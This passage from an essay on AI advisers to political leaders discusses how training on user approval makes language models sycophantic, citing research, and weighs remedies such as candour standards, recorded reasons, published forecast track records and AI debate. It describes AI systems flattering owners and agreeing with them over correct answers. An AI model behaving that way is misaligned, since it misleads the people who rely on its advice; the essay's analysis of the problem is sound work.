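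*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018), by the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu, proposes an AI that would take a person's own moral principles and work out which choice best fitted them. The AI would apply those principles more consistently than she could, and she could still reject its advice. She would not control each conclusion, but the design would not by itself give her a reason to follow one she disliked.

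### How training on approval brings dependence back

An AI with no career to protect may still flatter users who cannot punish it, because developers train models partly on users' ratings. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed data of this kind and found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched their views. Both people and the automated graders trained to imitate them sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

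The more information a model trained for approval has about its owner, the better it can agree with her. Her notes on her plans and assumptions may therefore help it flatter her, though the same notes may help a model trained for accuracy. Guidance from the owner would then once again make her adviser less independent. This would be harder to notice than pressure on a human analyst, because the pressure would have occurred during training, before the owner first used the model.

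Competition could have a similar effect even if developers stopped training on ratings. In a hypothetical market, 5% of owners with a candid AI switch to an agreeable one each month, and 2% of those with an agreeable AI switch the other way. Although the candid AI keeps 95% of its customers each month, its market share eventually settles at about 29%, the point at which about 1.4% of all owners switch in each direction each month. Its developer would then have a commercial reason to make the next version more agreeable.

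### Making it harder to shop for agreement

If every supplier had to meet the same standard of candour, an owner would gain less by leaving, because a more compliant supplier would be harder to find. In the invented market, halving the rate at which owners leave the candid AI would raise its share from 29% to 44%. *Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, proposed such standards, along with institutions that would test AI systems before and after their release. It also acknowledged that political interests could capture those institutions and use them for censorship or propaganda.

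That danger is greatest when the owner writes the standard the adviser must meet. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and he named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma models should avoid. The buyer decides what counts as neutral, even though a candid developer might welcome the principle. Anthropic's experience also suggests that a limit kept by one supplier is fragile when its competitors will drop it. No agreement among suppliers can bind an owner who downloads a capable open model and retrains it herself.

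Governments could make it slightly harder for leaders to reject advice by requiring them to record their reasons. Britain does something similar with public spending. If a minister insists on spending that the department's most senior civil servant considers improper or poor value, the official can ask for a written direction, which the department normally publishes. The spending still goes ahead, but the minister has to take responsibility for it. With an AI adviser, software could automatically store the question, the answer and the leader's reason for not following it.

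A leader could avoid the record by not asking the question, or by asking an AI outside the system. She might also give "wider considerations" as her explanation every time. The duty would work best if it required an assessment for each decision on a fixed list of important ones, so that she could not choose when to consult the adviser. Even then, it would penalise only ignoring advice without explanation, and a reviewer would have to read the explanations.

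Published track records could help owners value accuracy. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An AI that gives ten events a 90% chance, nine of which occur, scores 0.09. One that always gives 50% scores 0.25. A flatterer that gives a 99% chance to whatever its owner hopes for, and is right 70% of the time, scores 0.29, which is worse than always giving 50%.

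A track record is weaker evidence of good advice than of good forecasting. If an AI warns that an ally will withdraw and the leader prevents it by changing course, the warning will look like a mistake. Developers may also publish only flattering results, so an outside body would have to choose the questions. *ForecastBench* (2024), by Ezra Karger and colleagues, scores models on events that have not yet happened, so they cannot have learned the answers in training. A good score would still be only indirect evidence of how well a model would advise on a secret decision of a kind that arises once a decade.

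A second AI could argue against the first. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). People answered questions about a story they couldn't read, while two AI debaters who could read it argued for different answers. These human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people without the debate. The judges had no stake in the answer, unlike a leader who has already announced her policy.

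A stubborn leader could still benefit from a second AI adviser, but with many more she could keep asking until one agreed with her. Suppose she gets 60% of yes-or-no decisions right alone, each AI gets 80% right, and all their mistakes, including hers, are independent. Suppose also that she changes her mind only if every AI she consults contradicts her.

| AIs consulted | Decisions she gets right |
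|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 64% |

A second AI helps because two are less likely than one to talk her out of a correct decision. With ten, at least one will nearly always agree with her, so she learns almost nothing. Real models often share training data and methods, so their mistakes would overlap and a second one would add less than it does here. Under the Pentagon's plan to use several models, officials could put a question to a fixed pair and read both answers, or keep asking until one model agreed with them.
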